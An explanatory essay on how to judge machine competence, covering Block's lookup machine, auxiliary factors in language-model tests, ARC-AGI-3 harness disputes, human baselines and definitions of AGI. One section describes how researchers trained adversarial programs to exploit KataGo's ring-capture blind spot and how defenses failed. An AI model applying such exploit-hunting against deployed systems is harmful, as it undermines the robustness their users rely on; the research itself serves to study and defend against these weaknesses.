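When a machine does well at something like language or mathematics, people expect its success to come from a real ability. A mechanistic chauvinist doubts this if the machine works differently from a human. Even when a language model matches or beats the average person, the chauvinist takes its different strategy as evidence that its solution lacks generality, meaning that it won't extend to new cases. Millière and Rathkopf summarize this attitude in a slogan: "All cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds."

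Their main example is addition. Suppose a model has learned a general method for adding numbers that differs somewhat from the one people use. Its ability to add depends on whether its method is robust and works for numbers it wasn't trained on. The difference alone doesn't show that the model can't really add, and the model might even add better than people do.

In a preprint of the same paper, Millière and Rathkopf describe a contrasting case, a model that relies on a giant table of memorized sums. Such a model would not be competent at addition, they write, because it couldn't apply what it had stored to new problems. A table covering every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 would have 100 million entries (10,000 × 10,000). It would give the correct answer for every one of those pairs but none for 10,000 + 1. A test that used only numbers below 10,000 couldn't distinguish the table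 from a general method.

Millière and Rathkopf think that how a machine works matters. They reject resemblance to humans as the test of competence and use generality and flexibility instead. The addition table fails that test because it can't go beyond its entries, and it would still fail if people also added from memorized tables.

The dispute over whether language models know syntax shows how experts can make this mistake. The models produce grammatical sentences and largely agree with people about which sentences are acceptable. Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky would still deny that the models know syntax, on the grounds that they are statistical systems for predicting the next word. Yet Millière and Rathkopf cite growing evidence from studies of the models' internals that they represent the nested structure of sentences, though perhaps through computations that linguistic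 theory doesn't describe. If knowing syntax requires the particular machinery that linguists attribute to humans, the models fail by definition, however well they handle new sentences.

Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these abilities as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds." Researchers can use such kinds to decide what to look for first without requiring every thinker to fit them. Millière and Rathkopf offer this as a reply to the thought that human cognition might still seem the only proper standard, especially since the models learned from human writing. They expect that the research may eventually lead to new categories that suit machines better than the human ones do.

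This seems right, though some extra doubt about an unfamiliar method is reasonable until someone has tried it on new cases. Unlike a mechanistic chauvinist's doubt, reasonable doubt shrinks as the successes add up.

### A machine that answers from a list

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block described a famous example similar to the memorized table: a machine that could hold a sensible conversation for an hour without thinking. A very large team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation of that length. When the interrogator types a first line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the next one. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Block held that this machine is about as intelligent as a toaster, and that any intelligence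 in its replies belongs to the programmers.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If an interrogator had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, there would be 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible histories after ten turns. That is more than the number of atoms in a human body, and each history would need its own reply. But Block didn't need the machine to be practical. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is simply a capacity for sensible behavior, and that idea is wrong if even an imaginary machine could behave sensibly without intelligence.

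The complete list would be impossibly large, so a program that fits in a data center and converses sensibly for an hour about anything can't be reading its replies from one. It must use a more compact method, which has to handle many different conversations in the same way, and that takes at least some generality. The program could still combine general methods with a great deal of memorized text, so this argument shows that it isn't Block's machine but not how far its abilities extend.

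For a forecaster, the most useful part of the example is that the machine passes every one-hour test but cannot reply in minute 61. Nobody could predict this failure from the transcripts, which would read like those of a thoughtful person, but anyone who knew about the list could predict it to the minute. A helpline that ended all calls after an hour could still use the machine with complete confidence.

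### The gap in KataGo's Go

Go provides a real example of excellent results with a hidden gap. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program, was the strongest publicly available Go player in 2022. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program then searches ahead from promising moves. Researchers measure this search in visits per move, roughly the number of positions the program examines. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

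In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of copying it. While planning, it could feed positions into KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's internal settings.

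The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules favored the attacker. A Go player might attribute these losses to an auxiliary factor, something outside the ability being tested that makes a capable system fail. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

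This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. KataGo did better with much more search, but the attacker still won 36 of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Yet the attacker is a bad Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

People can use the trick too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against other top programs.

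KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to the program's practice games. This stopped the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained it further until it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers to test each of three defenses: more practice on such positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defense, and a different type of neural network. The first three rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. The attackers and amounts of search differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the defenses.

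| Program under attack | Defense | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Further practice, including newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Specially trained KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
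| New Go program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses helped somewhat. According to *Beyond the Board*, from the research institute FAR.AI, the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, one newly trained attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. But no defense withstood every new attacker. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, though one quite different attack got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

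The variations look much alike to a person, and anyone can explain to a novice how to defend against them. So KataGo plays better than any human but lacks something amateurs learn easily. A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo nearly has the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training would fix, or has so many small errors that someone can always find another. The later results make the first possibility look less likely, at least for the training methods people have tried.

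The comparison with humans isn't entirely fair, though. An attacker can play thousands of games against the same unchanging copy of KataGo until something works, but nobody can do that to a Go champion. A champion would also notice after losing two games to the same trick, while KataGo's network stays the same until someone retrains it. People may have blind spots of their own that only an attack like this could reveal. But the ring is still a gap by human standards, because people handle it correctly the first time someone explains it to them.

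### When the mechanism should change a verdict

In each of these cases, the way a machine works is evidence about how it will do on cases that nobody has tested. Suppose that a system gets a fraction *p* of the tested kinds of case right, and would get a fraction *q* of the untested kinds right. If untested kinds make up a fraction *f* of the real work, its overall success rate is

(1 − *f*)*p* + *fq*.

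Tests give a good estimate of *p*, the success rate on the kinds of work they cover, but knowing how the system works is one of the few ways to estimate *q*, the success rate on the kinds they don't. Suppose *p* is 98% and untested kinds make up a tenth of the work. If the system has a general method and *q* is 90%, the overall rate is 97.2%. If it depends on memorized answers and *q* is 20%, the overall rate is 90.2%. An employer might accept either rate for sorting mail, but a seven-point difference matters a great deal in a hospital.

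When *f* is close to zero, the mechanism hardly matters, which is why people can trust a toaster with sliced bread. It also matters little when someone can check every answer. Novaknown reports that six proof checkers have accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can therefore rely on the proof even though nobody can explain why it works.

An opponent looking for weak points can push *f* close to one. Ordinary Go players seldom build the rings that KataGo misjudges, so the weakness almost never matters in normal games, and professionals can still learn a lot from the program. But when an opponent knows the trick, nearly every game includes a ring. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Years of good results in ordinary use are therefore weak evidence that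 a system will hold up against fraudsters, hackers or anyone else with a reason to make it fail.

A claim about how a machine works should change our judgment of what it can do only if the claim helps us identify cases where the machine is likely to fail. For example, if a critic says that a machine adds by looking up answers in a table that stops at 9,999, we can test it on 10,000 + 1. The objection that the machine "doesn't really understand addition" doesn't point to any such case. If the machine passes the new test, the critic should drop the objection or name another case.

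Such claims can also be wrong. KataGo's developer reasonably suggested that the ring problem might come from the program's type of network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods. It might have learned a local rule for judging groups that fails when a group is large. If so, another type of network might avoid the problem. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program on a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it lost to the same kind of attack. They now suspect that the problem comes from training each program only against itself, though the cause may lie in deep learning more generally.

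Evidence about mechanism can also count in a machine's favor. If researchers looked inside a model and found a general procedure for addition, they would have reason to trust it on sums far longer than any they had tested. Usually they can't see the mechanism this clearly. Turing expected that engineers might one day build a working machine whose operation they couldn't describe, because their methods were largely experimental, which is a good description of today's neural networks. When the mechanism is unknown, the best substitute is to test the machine on cases that differ as much as possible from those it has already handled.

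People have an advantage over machines because we know a lot about how people fail. A doctor who has passed her exams might be tired or careless, but she is unlikely to mistake a wristwatch for a tumor. We don't have this knowledge about a new machine, so it is reasonable to test it more widely than her. Once it has passed those tests, it isn't reasonable to keep rejecting it for working differently than she does.

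Suppose a hospital's radiologists say that software can't be trusted to read scans because it doesn't know what illness is. The hospital should ask them which scans the software will misread as a result. If they can't name any, they have given no reason to change the forecast of the software's accuracy. If they expect it to miss tumors in patients with metal implants, because few such patients appeared in its training data, the hospital can test it on scans from such patients.

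## Testing machines and people fairly

Suppose a hospital tests its software on scans from patients with metal implants, and the software misses half of the tumors. The software may be unable to recognize a tumor next to metal, or a technician may have shrunk the images so much before uploading them that a radiologist would have missed the same tumors. The hospital should reject the software in the first case and repeat the test in the second, so it has to find out which happened.

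### Performance and competence

The hospital needs to distinguish performance from competence, as the linguist Noam Chomsky did in 1965. Firestone (2020) describes competence as the knowledge inside a system that underlies an ability. Millière and Rathkopf expect the objection that only people have knowledge, so they define competence without referring to knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance is how closely the system's behavior actually matches that standard.

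Infants can fail a test of something they may already know. The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that before about nine months of age, infants don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he inferred that they don't know the toy still exists. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, explains that many later researchers disagreed, because infants may know the toy exists but forget to look for it, or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

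Judging ability "under ideal conditions" can overlook too many practical limits, though. With unlimited paper and patience, almost any adult could multiply two 50-digit numbers, but nobody would hire a person to do it. A forecaster mostly needs to know what a machine can do under conditions an employer could provide.

### Extra demands

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test always lacks the ability being tested. Models often fail because of an extra demand, something the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Three disputes show how researchers have argued about such demands. The models involved are several years old, but people still make the same testing mistakes.

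Hu and Frank (2024) wanted to know whether language models are sensitive to grammar. One way to find out is to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied," and ask it to reply with the number of the better sentence. The other way is to ask nothing. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. So Hu and Frank could simply check whether

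log P(every child has studied) > log P(every child have studied).

This direct method gave different, often better, results than the question did. Hu and Frank concluded that answering the question requires an extra ability, making explicit judgments about sentences. A small child who speaks grammatically might also struggle with it. But a publisher who wants to use a model for proofreading needs those judgments, so the question is the better test for that purpose.

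Extra demands can also affect one side of a comparison more than the other. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) compared people with language models on nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." The verb "are" has to agree with "keys," despite the words between them. People did better than the models on the hard cases. Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few worked examples before the test sentences, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

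The people's training could have taught them the skill instead of revealing it, just as Lampinen's examples could have for the models. That possibility is therefore no reason to train only one group.

The third dispute was about analogies. Webb and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" GPT-3 was more accurate than people on three of four sets of analogy problems and came close on the other. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then altered the alphabet by reordering some letters or replacing letters with symbols, and told the solver what the new alphabet was. Suppose b and u trade places, so that the alphabet begins a, u, c, d and later runs s, t, b, v. If auc changes to aud, then rst should change to rsb, because b now comes after t. People solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, but the GPT models did substantially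 worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' skill at analogy wasn't robust.

Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the altered puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models of the time did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the alphabet on the page. They think this difference could explain the gap between people and models.

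Counting probably explains part of the drop. But Lewis and Mitchell also altered number puzzles and analogies between stories, and in most cases the models again lost more accuracy than people did. Comparing two stories doesn't require counting letters, so the drop there needs another explanation.

### Too little computation, and interference

A student who can't solve a problem in her head may solve it with pen and paper. Language models are similar. Theorists have shown that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve many step-by-step problems if it has to answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps lets it solve more of them.

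Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model from Geiping and colleagues (2025) that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researchers choose before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone who is making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because "the ____ were too big." The model favored "jars" after a few repetitions but settled on "glow sticks" after more. Only the number of repetitions had changed, so the first answer was poor evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

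The remaining auxiliary factor in Millière and Rathkopf's account is interference between mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). The network developed a general method, but it had also memorized answers to its practice problems, and these interfered on new problems until further training removed them. A tester can't fix this by rewording the questions, and anyone who uses the network before that training will get wrong sums. But interference matters for forecasts, because a model that already contains a good method may need only a little more training to use it reliably.

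With enough ingenuity, a model's defenders could blame every failure on an auxiliary factor. They should have to show that removing the factor improves the results, without supplying the ability being tested. A calculator is a fair aid in a physics exam but not in an arithmetic exam. Millière and Rathkopf count a failure against the ability if it comes from the same parts of the system that explain its successes, but not if it comes from other parts.

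### One model, two scores

A current dispute concerns ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, then reach the goal. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, defines general intelligence partly by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people.

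A language model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticizes the official harness for throwing away the model's private reasoning after every action and deleting the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see recent moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to figure out the game again on every turn. OpenAI made the harness keep the reasoning and summarize old material instead of deleting it, as ChatGPT does. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

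ARC Prize answered that it uses the same setup for every company's models to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It has since begun to report two scores, one from a standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves, and one from an adapted harness, which uses the memory features its maker designed for it. The table shows OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best results for GPT-6 Astra from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and results for the other two models from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

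| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than reasoning effort. It scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with no reasoning, but at most 62.7% in the standard harness at any reasoning setting. The choice of harness can also change which model looks best. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, at roughly 80%. On ARC Prize's *Results* list, which doesn't separate the two harnesses, it scores 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2 at 100%.

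The standard score is useful for comparing models when they all get the same minimal help. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That may be right, but the conditions are harder than those people face, because a human player remembers what she was thinking one move ago. In this respect, the adapted harness puts the model in a position closer to a person's. Its score is also more useful to a business that wants to know what it could automate, because the business would leave the memory features on.

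ARC Prize also tried a third setup, in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game, it built a maze solver, then added programs for combat and moving guards. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together. An employer may care only about that combined performance, but it isn't fair to compare it with the performance of people working unaided.

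The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. The games are a bigger problem for that claim than the harness. ARC Prize, which doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Even in the fairest possible harness, a perfect score would only measure performance on these games.

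### Who the humans are

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both can be true, because a game that only some people solve is still solvable by humans.

The scoring also favors successful players, because the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. Suppose ten people try a level, and four finish it in 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. The baseline is then 35 actions, although most of the group never finished. So GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% was below the average tester's, but much closer to it than to an imaginary human's 100%.

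An earlier test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, has the same ambiguity. It consists of static puzzles instead of games, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people solved 100% of them. This means that at least two people solved each puzzle the organizers selected, out of the two to ten who tried it. A puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could therefore count as solved by humans, and no individual needs to have scored close to 100%.

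In other ways the ARC-AGI-3 baseline is better than most. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and didn't select them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, which gave them a reason to keep trying. They attempted about nine games per session, or one every ten minutes, and some might have solved more with extra time.

Many human baselines are weak. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Wei and colleagues (2025) that found recurring faults. Researchers tested only a few people, or whoever was easy to recruit. They gave people different questions from the models, and didn't report how uncertain the human score was. That uncertainty can be large. If 14 out of 20 people answer a question correctly, the true share in the population they came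 from could plausibly be anything from about 48% to 85%, so we can't tell whether a model that scores 80% is above or below the human average.

Cost comparisons can mislead in similar ways. ARC Prize's human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also calculated the price of the electricity that would run a brain for the session, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent per game. It suggested that this figure is closer to the right comparison for an AI's cost. For a forecast of automation, the relevant figure is the $12.78, because employers have to pay people for their time.

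### A scale for the whole population

Even a careful baseline describes only people like those who took the test. Romero and colleagues want to rate questions by the share of the world's population that could answer them. If that share is *p*, the level of the question is

L = −log_B(*p*),

where the base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. At B = 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, and one that 10% can answer is at level 1. A question that 1% can answer is at level 2, because 0.01 = 10⁻². A machine that reliably answers questions at level 2 is doing what one person in a hundred could do, which is much more precise than calling it "human-level." If ARC-AGI-2's testers were typical of the world, a puzzle that two out of ten of them solved would be at level 0.7, and one that all ten solved would be at level 0.

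Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues estimate *p*. They start with tests that have published human results, such as the PISA exams for 15-year-olds. Then they ask language models to adjust the results for differences between the test takers and the rest of the world, such as age, schooling and how much people forget after leaving school.

To check the method, researchers gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. The estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, and by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. The TIMSS estimates had a correlation of around 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results, so adjusting the results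 seems to have been worse than leaving them alone.

Errors in estimating how many people can answer a question matter most for hard questions. If 1% of people can answer a question and the estimate is 4%, the question is rated level 1.4 instead of level 2. The same three-point error on a question that half of people can answer changes its level by less than 0.03. The method is therefore least reliable at the top of the scale, where people argue about whether AI has passed the experts.

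Romero and colleagues also found that existing difficulty ratings rise at different rates for different abilities. An earlier project had rated questions from 0 to 5 on many separate abilities, assuming that each step up makes success ten times rarer. By the new estimates, a step makes success about 5 times rarer for knowledge but 32 times rarer for volume, the amount of material that a question involves. Three steps make success about 130 times rarer on the first scale and 33,000 times rarer on the second. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that a model at "level 3" in both is equally impressive at both.

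A population scale still orders questions by how hard *people* find them. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same questions when difficulty is measured well. But a model that solves level 4 problems may still get some level 0 problems wrong.

### Exams that flatter machines

A medical exam doesn't test whether candidates can count the people in a waiting room, because anyone who could pass the exam can do that. Exams for people leave out most of what a job requires, on the assumption that people who have the tested skills also have the others, so they can overstate what a machine with uneven abilities can do.

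Mitchell gives further reasons why high scores can mislead. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may piece together an answer from similar questions. It may also use a shortcut, an accidental pattern in the test that points to the right answer. She proposes six principles for testers, which are to watch for their own habit of seeing human qualities in machines, run control experiments, vary the questions, examine how the system got its answers, separate performance from competence, and study errors and negative results.

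Her best example of a control experiment is Oscar Pfungst's study of Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in 1904 for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans could do it even when his trainer was away, and an official investigation concluded that his abilities were real. Pfungst, a psychologist, then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been watching people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping. Many observers had been convinced partly because a person who gave the same answers would have known arithmetic.

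Researchers who study people make such mistakes too. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill. In one scene a second puppet pushed it up, and in another a third puppet pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants chose each puppet about half the time. The original researchers defended their result with new experiments, but in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell thinks this kind of checking and retesting is common in psychology and too rare in AI.

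Her own group looked for shortcuts in ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles in which the solver sees pairs of colored grids and works out the rule that turns one into the other. They gave the puzzles to people and to three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, and asked for both the answer and the rule. When people got the answer right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. The models received the colors as numbers, and some of their rules relied on properties of those numbers, which a person looking at colors would never see.

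Marking a model down just for using an unusual rule would be mechanistic chauvinism. But a rule based on the colors' code numbers would fail if someone renumbered the colors, even though the puzzle would be the same. So a tester can renumber the colors and check whether the model still solves the puzzle.

The same study found that accuracy, which overstated the models' reasoning when they received numbers, understated it when they received pictures. The models did badly with pictures, but sometimes they stated the right rule and failed only because they had misjudged something like the size of the grid.

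### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests skills that exams for people leave out. Its 544 questions come in groups of four closely related ones. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best of the 18 models tested answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The consistency score is stricter because a model must succeed on all the variants in a group. The same five models average 85.8% on this score, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

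Even random mistakes make a model's score drop when it must get all four questions in a group right. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time would get all four right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If it lacked an ability altogether, it would miss every question in the same groups, and its scores for single questions and whole groups would be nearly equal. The results look more like scattered mistakes, and the top five models got at least one question right in every group.

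People also make careless mistakes on easy questions, so a fair comparison should use their actual consistency score instead of assuming it would be 100%. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions where a leading model's failure would be surprising, so the results don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, much as a test made of optical illusions wouldn't show how well people see.

Scattered mistakes still matter when nobody checks the work. A model that reads one sign correctly may misread the next, and a single successful demonstration doesn't show how often that happens. A buyer should run the same task many times, with small changes, before relying on the model.

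Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helps much less on these questions than on questions about text, so too little computation probably isn't the main cause. Whether poor visual perception counts as an auxiliary factor depends on what the model is used for. A law firm that wants a model to summarize contracts can ignore its mistakes in counting coffee mugs, but a hospital that wants one to read scans can't.

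## Choosing a standard of machine ability

A law firm can judge contract software by how well it summarizes contracts. But judging a system's overall ability requires a standard that sets which tasks count, how much each one counts, and what a good result is. Researchers have proposed many such standards, some based on humans and some designed to leave humans out.

No experiment can show which standard is correct. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who asked whether a definition was satisfactory instead of whether it was true. A satisfactory definition stays fairly close to ordinary usage, is exact and simple, and leads to useful findings. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 meters would be exact and simple, but nobody means that by the word. Zoologists made the category "fish" more useful by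 excluding whales, although ordinary usage included them. For a forecaster, a useful standard helps predict what work a machine could take over.

### A standard without humans

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

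Here π is the agent, which is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. An environment, μ, such as a maze or a game, responds to each action with a new observation and perhaps a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so a complicated environment has a high K. The sum Σ_μ adds up the results for every environment a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

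The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts 1/1,024 as much. A chess program would get a low score because it collects rewards in only one environment. The formula doesn't refer to brains, language or jobs, so it doesn't make human cognition the standard.

But nobody can calculate the score exactly. Confirming K would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those programs run forever. Researchers can only estimate the score from a sample of environments.

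The score also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure length. A game might take 40 bits to describe in one language and 50 in another. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, c, but this can change the weights by a factor of up to 2^c. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a suitable reference machine, any computable agent can come close to the highest possible score. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran objected that the formula ranks agents by how they do on problems drawn from one particular probability distribution, and that someone who doubts that any distribution is objectively correct has little reason to call the winner universally intelligent.

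Leaving humans out therefore doesn't remove the need to choose which tasks matter. It also makes the standard nearly useless for forecasting jobs. A program that simulated a radiology department would be enormous, so an agent's success there would add almost nothing to its score.

### Standards built around people

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who designed the original ARC puzzles and co-founded ARC Prize, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can increase it as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. If two programs play a new game equally well, one after 100 practice games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided it didn't start with more relevant knowledge.

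Chollet accepted that no system can learn everything efficiently, so a test has to cover a limited range of tasks. He chose the human range because it is the only one in which we know how to recognize and compare intelligence. He also wanted tests to state what knowledge they assume, and to assume only what people have from early childhood, such as a sense of objects and small numbers. His choice is debatable, but it isn't anthropocentric bias, because he gives a reason for it.

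His standard suits questions about new work, such as how soon a system could take on a task that nobody trained it for. It matters less for tasks the system was trained on, since a company that needs invoices sorted doesn't care how many invoices the developer used in training.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, proposes a checklist instead. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The checklist is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. It gives a weight of 10% to each of ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%,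 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, though both models are now well out of date. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

Weighting the ten abilities equally keeps the total simple but makes it easy to misread, because no employer needs all ten equally. A system that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90%, yet each day it would have forgotten what its colleagues taught it the day before.

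*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), also lists ten abilities, which it calls faculties, but proposes a profile of ten separate scores instead of a single total. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give a system private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, and calculate the percentage of these people the system beats. Burnell and colleagues have so far published profiles only of imaginary systems, and they say that good tests of attention, learning, metacognition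 and social cognition are still largely missing.

One of their benchmarks is a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties. This is a much harder standard than being as good as the average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (½¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fail.

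Burnell and colleagues also expect that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. This is a mild version of the necessity premise. They make it easier to accept by defining each faculty by what a system accomplishes and granting that some features of human thought may not matter for machines.

### The claim that humans are specialists too

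All three standards assume that people are general enough to set the range. But *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) argues that evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed, such as walking, seeing and planning, and that we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. We call Magnus Carlsen good at chess because we compare him with other people, but programs that play far better are now easy to write. Some animals navigate by echoes much better than we can.

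The chess example confuses breadth with depth. Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well people can play chess, not on how many kinds of thing they can learn. Carlsen could presumably also learn plumbing or Portuguese. Echolocation is a better example because it is a whole kind of task that people do poorly.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that brains are general in the way computers are, since they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have very little of these. They are right that these limits matter in practice. A person with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand, but at one position a minute, they would need about 380 years to match one second of the machine's work.

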